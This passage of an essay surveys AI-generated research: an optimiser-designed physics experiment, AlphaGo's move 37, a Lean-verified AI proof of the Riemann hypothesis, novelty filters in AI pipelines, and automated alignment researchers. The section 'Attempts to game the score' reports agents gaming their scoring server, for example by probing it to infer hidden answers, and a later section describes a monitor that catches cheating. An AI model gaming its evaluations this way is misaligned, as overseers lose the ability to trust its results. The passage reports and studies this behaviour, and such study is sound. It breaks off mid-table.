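That was a sensible guess, because when a student's program contradicts thirty years of accepted practice, the most likely explanation is a bug, and optimisers do exploit flaws in their own scoring, as Urania did. The group therefore analysed the finished design mathematically, separately from the search, and confirmed that it would work. *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (2022) includes the design. Krenn could believe that the idea was probably wrong and still pursue it, because the calculation took so little effort. If the only test had been to ask other specialists in quantum optics, most of them would presumably have agreed with his first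 reaction.

In December 2024, Xiao-Song Ma's group at Nanjing University reported a laboratory test of the design in *Entangling independent particles by path identity* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2024). They built the four sources from crystals and lasers and ran a Bell test, which combines measured correlations into a number S. If the photons carried answers fixed in advance, S could not exceed 2. The group measured 2.27 ± 0.08. They also entangled Alice's and Bob's photons while detecting only one of the two helpers, which ordinary swapping can't do. The match to the ideal state was 0.61 with one helper detected and 0.87 with both, where 1 is perfect and anything above 0.5 proves entanglement. Krenn is a co-author, so the test did not come entirely from outsiders, but the photon counts did not depend on his opinion of the design. *Automated discovery of high-dimensional multipartite entanglement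 with photons that never interacted* (2025) has since extended the idea to more complicated states shared across several locations.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played a Go match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In the second game, it played its 37th move on the fifth line from the edge, although convention at that stage favoured the third or fourth. Commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo won that game and went on to win the match four games to one.

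Part of AlphaGo had learned from records of human games to predict strong players' moves, and it estimated the chance of a person choosing this move at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo played it anyway, because that prediction only guided a search through possible continuations, and a second component, trained on games AlphaGo played against itself, estimated who would win from each position. A program trained only to imitate people, or trained on commentators' ratings, would hardly ever have tried the move. Training on verdicts narrows a system in this way, and AlphaGo avoided the problem because the rules of Go determine who won, regardless of anyone's opinion of the moves.

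A teacher reviewing a pupil's game would probably have marked move 37 as an error. The check was to play on and count the score, but this tests a player much better than it tests a move, because a game has around 200 moves and AlphaGo could have won despite a bad one. In the fourth game, which it lost, AlphaGo also played several moves that looked like mistakes and were mistakes. Its record over many games is a better reason to take move 37 seriously. Researchers have since tried to teach human experts the concepts that such programs use.

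### The Riemann hypothesis

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that mathematics may have had its own move 37 in November 2026. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that certain zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers all lie on a single line. If they do, the count of primes up to any size stays as close to its expected value as possible. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of this and of a more general version, found with the company's model Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, with no accompanying paper.

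Experts would ordinarily have had good reason to ignore Claude and Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) points out that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that forecasters had expected a proof around 2035, and that Claude, asked about a 40-day window, gave a probability of 0.05%. Alpöge is a serious number theorist, which would have earned the proof some attention, but not enough for a full reading. The written version is about 60,000 pages long, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), so a referee reading fifty pages a day would need more than three years.

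*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI and released the same day as the AI proof. A leading number theorist had been reading it for months, which is the ordinary way to check a proof. Within about eight hours of its release, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Months of expert reading had not settled whether the draft was correct, whereas the AI proof had a verdict within a day even though people could not read it.

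Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified Alpöge's proof on 21 November on four grounds. The formal statement of the hypothesis was right, since experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The code compiled without errors for dozens of people. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement, not an easier one with the same name. Lean's own kernel (the core program that verifies each logical step) and several checkers by other programmers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, given the usual axioms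 of set theory.

Only the formal statement called for human judgement, and it is short. Nobody had to find the 17 million lines plausible.

Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that past bugs in Lean's kernel allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such flaws to prove something false. That is a good reason to use several independent checkers. But he bet that the Riemann Hypothesis proof would stand, partly because no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction so far, while several without one had.

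Understanding the proof is taking longer. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them and put this one last. Aaronson expects that distilling its ideas will probably take years. The proof's overall structure is already fairly clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes one hard estimate, which limits how far a weighted count of primes can rise above its expected value over very long ranges. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would push the count over that limit, so there are none. A symmetry of the function then rules out zeros to the left.

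The details of the proof are less well understood. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to a 265-page guide that he wrote with the help of three AI systems. The guide still assumes thirteen hypotheses without proving them, and the hard estimate depends on all of them. Within five days of the release, a group at Anthropic working with Claude had cut the Lean code to about 76,000 lines, and that version also passed its checks. Mathematicians clearly want to understand the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that the lecture theatre was packed when Thorne, a number theorist, spoke about it in Cambridge. Landymore reports that many mathematicians doubt the value of proofs that nobody can follow, since they want a proof to teach them something. This complaint is fair, but it concerns a true result,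 and without Lean the argument in November would have been about whether to read the proof at all.

### Coded parts, fixed statements

Krenn and colleagues expect their approach to work wherever there is an enormous space of designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a well-defined objective. People supplied all of these for the detector. Urania could arrange mirrors, lasers and beam splitters in ways nobody had thought of, but it could not introduce a new kind of component or detect whether the sensitivity score measured the wrong thing.

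The designs also rested on known physics. The ring worked much as an existing theory described, and the entanglement scheme drew on interference effects that specialists had studied since the 1990s. Neither idea was premature in Stent's sense, because logical steps connected each one to what physicists already accepted, although finding the steps for the ring took months. Adhikari and Krenn had the concepts they needed to understand the designs but still misjudged them at first sight. Their mistakes are a reason to trust plausibility judgements less in general, but they are weak evidence of how often experts dismiss ideas for which the concepts don't exist yet.

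The Riemann proof goes further, since Lean accepted it even though it contains new ideas that most number theorists have not absorbed. Lean could check the proof because mathematicians had long ago settled on a precise statement of the hypothesis. They had also wanted a proof for more than 150 years, so nobody had to be persuaded that it mattered. Lean would certify a pointless theorem too, as long as the proof was correct. If a model used a valuable new concept to prove a theorem that nobody had asked about, Lean could certify the proof and mathematicians might still never read it.

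Conceptual work poses a further difficulty. Engineers can use a more sensitive detector without knowing why it works, but a safety argument consists entirely of its reasons. A formal proof is also an argument, but a certificate covers only the formal version. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof beside it. To certify a safety argument in a similar way, somebody would first have to define "safe" as exactly as Mathlib defines Riemann's function, and people could assess that definition only by judging its plausibility.

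## Automated filters that reject ideas researchers later publish

Krenn's software could simulate every detector it designed, but most AI research pipelines write proposals in prose, and testing one can take hours of computing or weeks in a laboratory. Pipelines therefore usually discard some ideas before testing any, commonly because someone seems to have published them already. A second model generally judges this from a few abstracts, and some of these models reject most of the ideas that researchers go on to publish.

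### How pipelines screen their ideas

*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 17 pipelines and found that their screens differ a great deal. In The AI Scientist, a model searches a database of papers and reads ten results, repeating this up to ten times until it decides whether the idea is new. If it never decides, the pipeline treats the idea as old and drops it. CoI-Agent (short for Chain of Ideas) instead accepts an idea unless one of up to three searches finds a nearly identical paper, in which case it sends the idea back for rewriting with that paper attached.

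Chenglei Si and colleagues built another filter for a large study of whether language models can produce new research ideas. The filter finds the five papers most similar to a proposal, and a model judges whether each one tackles the same problem with the same approach. A single yes rejects the idea, so the model has five chances to reject a new idea by mistake. If it wrongly answered yes for one paper in five, and its errors were independent, the filter would reject 67% of new ideas.

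Some pipelines leave the final decision on an idea to people. AI-Scientist-v2 looks up related work while it revises an idea, and a person then chooses which idea to run. Robin compares hypotheses in pairs on five criteria, including novelty, and discards none. People then test its suggestions in the lab. By contrast, Google's AI co-scientist first does a quick review from the model's memory and drops hypotheses that seem familiar, then checks the rest against the literature.

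### Later papers as the answer key

An overseer doesn't normally find out what became of a rejected idea. Time-split evaluation gets round this by going back to a past date. Researchers let a system see only the papers published before that date, have it generate or judge ideas, and then compare the ideas with papers published afterwards. (The same comparison could help calibrate an archive of rejected work.)

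Liu and colleagues set a cutoff of March 2026 and used only models whose training data ended earlier. They started with 30 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, each cited by at least 50 papers that appeared after the cutoff. They left out surveys and datasets, which people often cite without building on the ideas. For each paper, they collected an earlier set of related work (its references and the papers that cited it before the cutoff) and a later set (the papers that cited it afterwards).

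Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then generated 100 follow-up ideas from each abstract, 3,000 in all. Claude Opus 4.6 listed each idea's contributions and compared each one with the eight nearest earlier papers and the eight nearest later papers. Liu and colleagues counted an idea as later-realised if the later papers had established at least one of its contributions and the earlier papers had established none. This left 407 ideas, about one in seven, and the researchers drew 400 at random, all of which a good filter should pass.

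A filter that passed everything would do perfectly on that test, so Liu and colleagues also built a set of ideas that a filter should reject. They took 100 spotlight papers from another conference, ICML 2026, and had Sonnet 4.6 disguise each one as a new proposal in four ways. The lightest disguise only changes "we did" to "we propose". The heaviest starts from a different theoretical problem, omits the method's name and the exact numbers, and should look like unrelated work to a hurried reader. After they dropped five papers for lack of comparison material, 380 disguised copies remained. Each filter judged every copy twice, first against a pool of up to 20 papers that included the original, and then with the original removed, when it should have passed the copy.

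| Filter | Disguised copies caught | Same copies rejected without the original in the pool | Later-realised ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' filter | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| The AI Scientist | 100% | 24% | 52% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 95% | 31% | 39% |
| CoI-Agent | 97% | 8% | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 97% | 5% | 1.5% |

Si and colleagues' filter caught every copy but also rejected nearly everything else. Subtracting the last column from the first gives a rough measure of skill, on which a perfect filter scores 100 and a coin toss scores 0. Si and colleagues' filter scores 4, The AI Scientist 48, CoI-Agent 93, and ClaimNov, which Liu and colleagues designed, 95. AutoResearchClaw, which compares keywords without using a model, rejected none of the 400 ideas but missed every copy with more than the lightest disguise.

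AI-Scientist-v2 leaves the choice to a person, so Liu and colleagues added the verdict themselves. Its 39% therefore shows how the model's reflections would work as a filter, not how often the pipeline loses ideas. The small difference between CoI-Agent and ClaimNov may be due to chance, because 14 of CoI-Agent's 15 wrong rejections came from ideas based on a single paper. Sonnet 4.6 wrote the ideas it judged. Models tend to favour their own writing, so any effect probably made the rejections rarer.

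### Judging an idea one claim at a time

Few good papers are new in every part. A filter that compares whole proposals must give a single yes or no to a mixture of old and new parts, and if it gives most weight to the old parts, it will reject much ordinary research.

ClaimNov has a small model split the proposal into one to four claims, each labelled as a problem, a method, a resource (such as a dataset) or a result. For each claim, ClaimNov finds the most similar claims of the same kind in earlier papers, usually between 10 and 40 of them. The model rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (complete). ClaimNov rescales these ratings to run from 0 to 1 and averages them, giving the closest match a weight of 1, the next a half, the next a quarter, and so on. The claim's novelty score is 1 minus this average. For example, if a claim has ten matches rated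 4, 2 and eight 1s, the rescaled ratings are 0.75, 0.25 and eight zeros, the weighted average is about 0.44, and the novelty score is 0.56. The proposal's score is a weighted average of its claims' scores, with problems counting most and resources least.

A stronger model, not that score, decides the outcome. It reads the full list of claims, matches and ratings, and judges whether any single paper does substantially what the proposal would do. It rejected 1.5% of the later-realised ideas when it read this list, and 11.8% when it read the eight most similar abstracts instead.

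*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* includes a case that suggests why abstracts mislead. A judge correctly called an idea that combined two concepts novel, agreeing with the idea's human reviewers. After reading separate papers on each concept, the judge dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients", though neither paper had combined them. A list of claims makes this mistake harder to make, because the combination appears as its own claim with no close match.

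Splitting an idea into claims doesn't help if the filter then rejects the idea for a single old claim. Liu and colleagues tried a rule that rejected a proposal if any central claim was already in the literature. It caught every disguised copy, but it also rejected 56.8% of the ideas that researchers later published. Much published research would fail such a rule. Liu and colleagues also rewrote as proposals 160 conference papers in which a reviewer had disputed the novelty of some contribution. The conference had accepted 62 of them anyway. ClaimNov rejected 3% of those 62, CoI-Agent 10%, The AI Scientist 53% and Si and colleagues' filter 81%.

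### How many of the 400 ideas were new

A model had decided which ideas counted as later-realised, so Liu and colleagues had people check 45 of the 400 by hand. They chose 25 at random and 20 that they had some reason to doubt. One annotator compared each idea with the 20 most similar earlier papers. The annotators judged 28 ideas new and 17 already done. After adjusting for how they had picked the sample, Liu and colleagues estimate that 60% of the 400 were new. Perhaps 160 ideas therefore didn't belong in the set, and a filter would have been right to reject them.

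This makes the rejection rates less certain but doesn't invalidate them. Of the 28 ideas that people confirmed, Si and colleagues' filter rejected 24, AI-Scientist-v2 rejected 14, The AI Scientist rejected 11, ClaimNov rejected two and CoI-Agent rejected none. That sample is small and not random, but in a separate check, The AI Scientist rejected 43% of the 305 ideas that a model from a different company also labelled as new.

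ClaimNov looks weaker in the audit than in the main test, because it rejected none of the 17 ideas that people judged already done. Liu and colleagues found the same leniency in a larger set of generated ideas, which a model had matched to earlier papers that seemed to do the same thing. ClaimNov rejected 18% of the 407 such ideas it checked, while the judge that read abstracts rejected 55%. These labels are also noisy, since people agreed with only 9 of the 15 they checked, but a version of ClaimNov rejected just one of those nine. Most unoriginal ideas overlap with earlier work less completely than a disguised copy does. ClaimNov's low rate of false rejection probably comes partly from passing almost everything, since it rejected only 2.9% of all 3,000 generated ideas.

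All these filters test whether an idea is new, not whether it is sound, so a method that cannot work will pass if nobody has published it. The answer key doesn't show that an idea is sound either, because a later paper shows only that somebody thought it was worth pursuing.

The filters rejected these ideas for being too familiar, whereas Polanyi's critics rejected his theory for being too strange. Every idea started from a recent, well-cited paper, and other researchers published at least part of it within about seven months. Rejecting such ideas is a loss, but they were hardly ahead of their time, so the test gives little evidence about premature dismissal.

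### Scoring ideas by the success of later papers

*HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) is an earlier time-split test that takes account of how well the later papers did. Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model from Meta, generated 200 ideas on ten topics in machine learning. Half came from a system that retrieved earlier papers first, and half from a plain request for an idea on the topic. The test checked the ideas against 27,589 papers from the 30 months after its June 2023 cutoff.

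A program converts every idea and paper into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a paper p matches an idea if the two lists are similar enough (at least 0.96 on a scale where 1 is identical). Each paper has an impact score

h(p) = 0.6 · c(p) + 0.4 · v(p)

where c(p) is its citation count, rescaled so that the most-cited paper in the answer key has 1 and the least-cited has 0, and v(p) is 1 if the paper appeared at one of seven leading conferences and 0 otherwise. An idea's HindSight score is the highest h(p) among its matches, or 0 if it has none. An idea that matches a leading conference paper with c = 0.1 therefore scores 0.06 + 0.4 = 0.46.

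In practice, the impact score mostly reflects whether a similar paper got into a good conference. The median score of the retrieval system's ideas was 0.403, which is what an idea would get for matching a leading conference paper whose citation count is 0.5% of the largest.

The retrieval system's ideas averaged 0.297 and the plain ideas 0.119. A model judge, Qwen3-32B, rated the two groups almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the retrieval system's ideas, the judge's novelty ratings correlated at −0.29 with the HindSight score, so ideas it rated as more novel tended to do worse. The relationship is modest, with one ranking accounting for about 8% of the variation in the other. For the plain ideas the correlation was −0.14, which could easily be chance.

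Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. But Qwen3 came out in 2025, so its training data could have included many papers in the answer key. A judge trained on the matching paper would be right to rate the idea as less novel, which alone would produce a negative correlation.

Jiang also sorted the ideas by whether the judge's overall rating and the HindSight score were above their medians. "Hidden gems" had a high HindSight score and a low judge rating, and "overhyped" ideas had the reverse.

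| | With retrieval | Without retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden gems | 23% | 13% |
| Overhyped | 26% | 34% |
| High on both | 17% | 6% |
| Low on both | 34% | 47% |

A judge that rated ideas at random would have produced nearly the same shares, so they don't show that this judge missed good ideas in particular. Of the 200 ideas, 59 had a high HindSight score and 117 had a low rating. If the two were unrelated, about 59 × 117/200, or 35, would be hidden gems, and there were 36. The same calculation predicts 59 overhyped ideas, and there were 60. The judge's overall rating contained almost no information about which ideas would match successful papers. A "low" rating was also not much of a rejection. One hidden gem, an idea for generating images in stages, got 7.33 out of 10, when the average idea got about 7.4.

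### Leaks, conformity and loose matches

Llama-3.3's training data runs to December 2023, six months past Jiang's cutoff. The model may therefore have been trained on any paper from the first six months of the answer key, though Jiang describes this gap as a safety margin. To prevent leaks, the training data should end before the answer key begins. One idea that did well on both measures, for controlling image generators with an adapter, matched IP-Adapter, an August 2023 paper with 1,397 citations. The score can't distinguish whether the model worked the idea out from earlier papers or had memorized it.

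Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, measured how much such leaks matter. Mao had a model write astronomy questions from the literature up to each of four dates, the last of which was the end of the model's training data. Later papers answered 14.7% of the questions from the first three dates, whose answers the model could have read, and 16.0% of those from the last date, whose answers it could not. That is reassuring, but the questions were broad, and remembering a particular paper could help more with a specific idea like the adapter. Mao has also published 200 questions, frozen on 17 August 2026, to be scored against papers from 2027 to 2030. *IdeaTaste* (2026) describes a test that its designers can rebuild each year, using the literature up to the end of one year and the next year's papers as the reference.

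A time-split score also rewards conformity with published work, as Jiang acknowledges. An idea that nobody publishes within 30 months gets zero, whatever its merits, and Polanyi's theory would have got zero for many years. One of Jiang's overhyped ideas was a game-theoretic framework for aligning systems made of several AI agents. The judge gave it 8 out of 10, but it matched no later paper. Jiang considers it too broad to be publishable and may well be right, but a sound conceptual proposal that arrived too early would have looked the same. *Reconstruction* (2026) rewards conformity even more, because it tests whether a model can recover a published paper's idea from the works that paper cites.

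Mao's scoring reduces the problem a little because it counts a question as a success if later research overturns the belief it challenges. One question doubted a published finding that the giant planet HD 209458b has unusually little water in its atmosphere, and three later analyses refuted the finding. However, a question can count only if someone later investigates it.

Even when researchers take up an idea, someone has to judge whether the later paper contains it. Mao had two people independently label the same 90 questions and papers. Their agreement was 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model judge classified 74% of the questions as ones that later papers had engaged with, and it still did so for 20% when Mao swapped in papers retrieved for a different question.

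Vague ideas are a particular problem because many papers can seem to fulfil them. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a model rate how broad each idea was without showing it any later papers. The share of ideas that matched a later paper rose from 20.5% for the most specific ideas to 40.6% for the broadest. Jiang instead found that grand and vague ideas matched nothing. Different matching rules probably explain this. Jiang's program requires very similar text, which a vague idea rarely shares with any one paper, while Li and colleagues used a model to decide whether a paper had carried out the idea.

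### Unstable judges and cautious scientists

A filter's rejection rate depends heavily on the model behind it. Liu and colleagues gave the same instructions and the same abstracts to three models. Of the ideas that researchers later carried out, one model rejected 6%, Sonnet 4.6 rejected 12% and the third rejected 26%. Even sending the prompt to Sonnet 4.6 through a different cloud service raised its rejections from 13 to 27 in a sample of 150 ideas.

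*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* found that a change of wording could reverse more than half of a judge's verdicts. It also tested the usual remedies, but more reasoning and literature searches helped little. Two purpose-built novelty checkers, one of them from the AI Scientist project, did worse than the cheapest plain prompt while costing up to 32 times as much. The rates in Liu and colleagues' table therefore apply to particular combinations of prompt and model, and a pipeline that changes either one may filter ideas quite differently.

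Many of the judges' mistakes are false acceptances. For *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs of ideas, each with one from a highly rated conference paper and one generated by a model, without knowing their sources. The strongest AI judge had got 25 of these pairs wrong. The professor preferred the human idea every time and considered none of the generated ones novel. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) likewise found a "novelty mirage", in which model judges consistently rate AI-written research questions as highly novel but human experts disagree.

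Searching the literature can strengthen the preference for vague ideas. For 26 early research ideas, *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) compared the version the researchers went on to carry out with an untested rewrite that a model had produced in one attempt. A judge that read only the text thought the researchers' version more novel in 19 pairs and the rewrite in 3, with the rest inconsistent. When a judge searched for earlier work on each novelty claim, it favored the researchers' version in 13 pairs and the rewrite in 9. The search found recent papers close to the researchers' specific claims, while several claims in the rewrites were too general to match anything. With only 26 pairs, the size of the shift is uncertain, but the mechanism is plausible and would make a filter reject precise ideas and accept vague ones.

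*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that invited scientists behind 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate AI-generated hypotheses about the questions they had studied. In response, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings. They were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own, even after adjusting for how novel, feasible and probable they thought the hypotheses were. How probable a hypothesis seemed mattered about two and a half times as much as how novel it seemed. More senior scientists were less willing to adopt the hypotheses, although they did not rate the hypotheses' quality lower.

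The scientists' ratings were partly sensible, since they had already tested their own hypotheses and had good reason to think a similar one was likely to be true. But the ratings would count against an unfamiliar idea twice, once because it doesn't resemble the scientist's own work and again because it seems improbable. Bao and colleagues trained a model on the ratings, and in biology it correctly predicted 67% of the time which of two hypotheses a scientist would find more probable. A pipeline that used this model as a filter would apply the scientists' sense of what is likely. The survey can't show whether the scientists rejected any good ideas, because it recorded their opinions and didn't track what happened to the ideas afterwards.

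### What the answer keys leave out

There is good evidence for one kind of false rejection, in which a filter mistakes a modest new idea for an old one. This error comes more from the filter's design than from the underlying model, since CoI-Agent ran on the same model as The AI Scientist and rejected none of the ideas that people had confirmed as new. Overseers can largely avoid it by asking for a near-identical earlier paper before they reject an idea. ClaimNov's record on unoriginal ideas suggests that this leads to more false acceptances, but nobody has yet measured the increase well because the labels for ordinary unoriginal ideas are so unreliable.

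There is also good evidence that model judges credit AI ideas with novelty that experts don't see in them. None of these tests measures how many accepted ideas were new but wrong, which is the more dangerous kind of false acceptance when the idea is a safety argument.

Of the 3,000 ideas in Liu and colleagues' study, 407 appeared in later papers and a little over 700 seemed to repeat earlier ones. A filter could reject all of the remaining 1,850 or so without lowering its score. Most of these were probably not worth publishing, but any real advance that researchers weren't yet ready for would be among them.

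## Automated alignment researchers whose ideas are scored by experiment

Pipelines such as The AI Scientist drop many ideas before testing them. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues instead let AI agents try whatever they liked on an alignment problem where one training run takes less than two hours, and ranked the results by a single number. A larger study by some of the same people at Anthropic followed in August.

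### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers can't experiment on that yet, so they study a small version of it called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model stands in for the people and a strong model for the AI system. The weak model labels training examples, some of them wrongly, and the strong model learns from those labels. The aim is to find a training method that makes the strong model do as well as it would have with correct labels.

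The usual measure is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. Suppose a teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points out that a student that imitates its teacher perfectly, including its mistakes, scores 0. To score higher, the student has to disagree with some of the teacher's labels.

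Wen and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best of these reached a PGR of 0.23.

Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 took over. Each proposed ideas, wrote the code, ran the experiments and sent its predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. They shared findings and code. After five days and 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000, their best method had a PGR of 0.97.

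That is a large gain, but the comparison favours the agents. The two people spent 14 person-days tuning known methods, while the agents had 800 hours and could invent new ones. The agents could also call the scoring server as often as they liked, so they were in effect practising on the test set, and 0.97 is probably a slight overestimate of how well the winning method works.

### Other tasks and a production model

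Data that the agents had not been optimising for provides a better test of their ideas. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method, with its settings retuned but its design unchanged, scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging computer code, about double the human baseline for code. Another strong method scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code, because it relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which are much weaker there.

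Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this in its summary as the agents' most effective method, but in the full write-up it is one that had scored 0.78. The method estimates how often the teacher errs on each kind of example, then corrects the labels using the student's own leanings. On the production data, those leanings were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited them poorly, since they tried only one simple way of doing so. They may be right, but this one failed transfer is the only evidence about production models.

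### Attempts to game the score

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right and told the student to choose it, which made the teacher unnecessary. On the coding task, agents ran the code against tests and read off the result. Others trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next.

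In the cleverest trick, the agents used the PGR returned by the server to work out hidden answers. They took the five examples they were least sure of, changed one prediction at a time and resubmitted. If the PGR went up, the new answer was correct.

The researchers had predicted none of these hacks, and patching the environment led to new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was severe, around ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic detected and disqualified the hacked entries, so they don't explain the 0.97 result. But they show that much of the work in such a study is protecting the score from hacks.

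### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) moves on to failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's opinion) and compliance with jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests). For each of ten failures, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read a shared literature survey and a leaderboard, ranked a few candidate methods, and trained a small model with the top-ranked one for about half an hour.

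Each method was tested on three to five benchmarks. Its score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap to perfect performance that it closed on each one, which makes it hard to score well by excelling on only one benchmark. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 43%, where an ordinary average would give 63%. A method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero.

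The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success. All ten also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen and kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than the untrained model in nearly all audits with Petri, a tool that uses one model to provoke bad behaviour from another in conversation.

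The methods did lower scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but their check could miss a drop of around ten points. Anthropic's summary says the methods did not degrade capabilities, while the current version of the paper says, more accurately, that they "largely" preserved them.

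Before training anything, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method and reasons, with at least five references and no results. The system later posted the paper unchanged beside the score, so no agent could improve its rationale after learning what had worked. A monitoring model compared each paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in substance. A later review found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly agents rerunning the same method hoping to score higher by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result.

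### Ideas from 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each published on at least one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea and could use AI assistants to search and write, but the concept had to be their own. The team then implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

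The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the humans had chosen, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues report that on jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap and the agents' best method closed 67%.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans submitted a written plan and never saw a result, while the agents revised their methods repeatedly. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards, and researchers at leading laboratories might have had stronger ideas. The first version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The title has since dropped "reliably", and the abstract now calls the human methods "one-shot".

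Anthropic's summary of the study makes the gap look wider by comparing 85% for the agents on deception with 20% for the humans. The 85% averages the agents' best methods over several runs, while the 20% averages all six human proposals. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method beat the best human proposal by only 20%, which puts that proposal at about 68%.

The team then ran 30 searches that each started from one of the human ideas and 30 that started wherever the agents chose. The two groups did about equally well. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, this is weak evidence that human ideas are useless, because all the agents had read the same survey of human research. But it does suggest that these agents no longer need a person to choose their starting point on well-studied problems.

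The two studies had opposite results on whether varied starting points help. In the April study, nine agents given different, deliberately vague directions made much more progress than nine given none, who soon crowded into a few approaches such as self-training (though even they reached almost three times the human baseline). In August, Chen and colleagues gave each of the five agents in a team a different human idea for preventing jailbreaks. These teams began with more variety but lost it within about 20 methods, and teams with no human ideas finished slightly ahead. Perhaps the leaderboard drew the agents towards the current leading method, or perhaps agents gain less from spreading out when the literature already has established solutions. Neither study distinguishes between these explanations.

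Two further runs, on sycophancy and power seeking, reversed the usual filter by rejecting unsurprising proposals. A model judge rated how surprising each proposal would be to a researcher who knew the literature, and the agents could train only those that scored above 60 out of 100. An agent whose proposal was rejected lost a turn but could try again. The winning methods' novelty ratings rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas.

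When the agents had to try unusual methods, benchmark scores were better than before on sycophancy and about equal on power seeking. In the Petri audits, the unusual method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, where it barely improved on the untrained model. Two runs are too few to tell whether novelty helps on average, but they show that there were good methods outside the range the agents would have explored on their own.

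### Cheap trials instead of taste

Researchers use "taste" to mean a sense of which ideas will work before anyone has tried them. An overseer who can run only a few trials depends on it heavily. Wen and colleagues doubt that it matters as much when an overseer can run many, and Anthropic suggests that agents could "brute force" their way to findings that a researcher with good taste would have reached directly.

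An example with invented numbers shows when this holds. There are again 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are real advances. A fairly good judge favours 30% of the advances and a prejudiced one only 5%, and both favour 10% of the other ideas. The overseer tests the judge's favourites first, then tests others at random if there is money left. Each trial correctly shows whether an idea is a real advance.

| Trials the overseer can afford | Advances found with the good judge | Choosing at random | With the prejudiced judge |
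|---|---|---|---|
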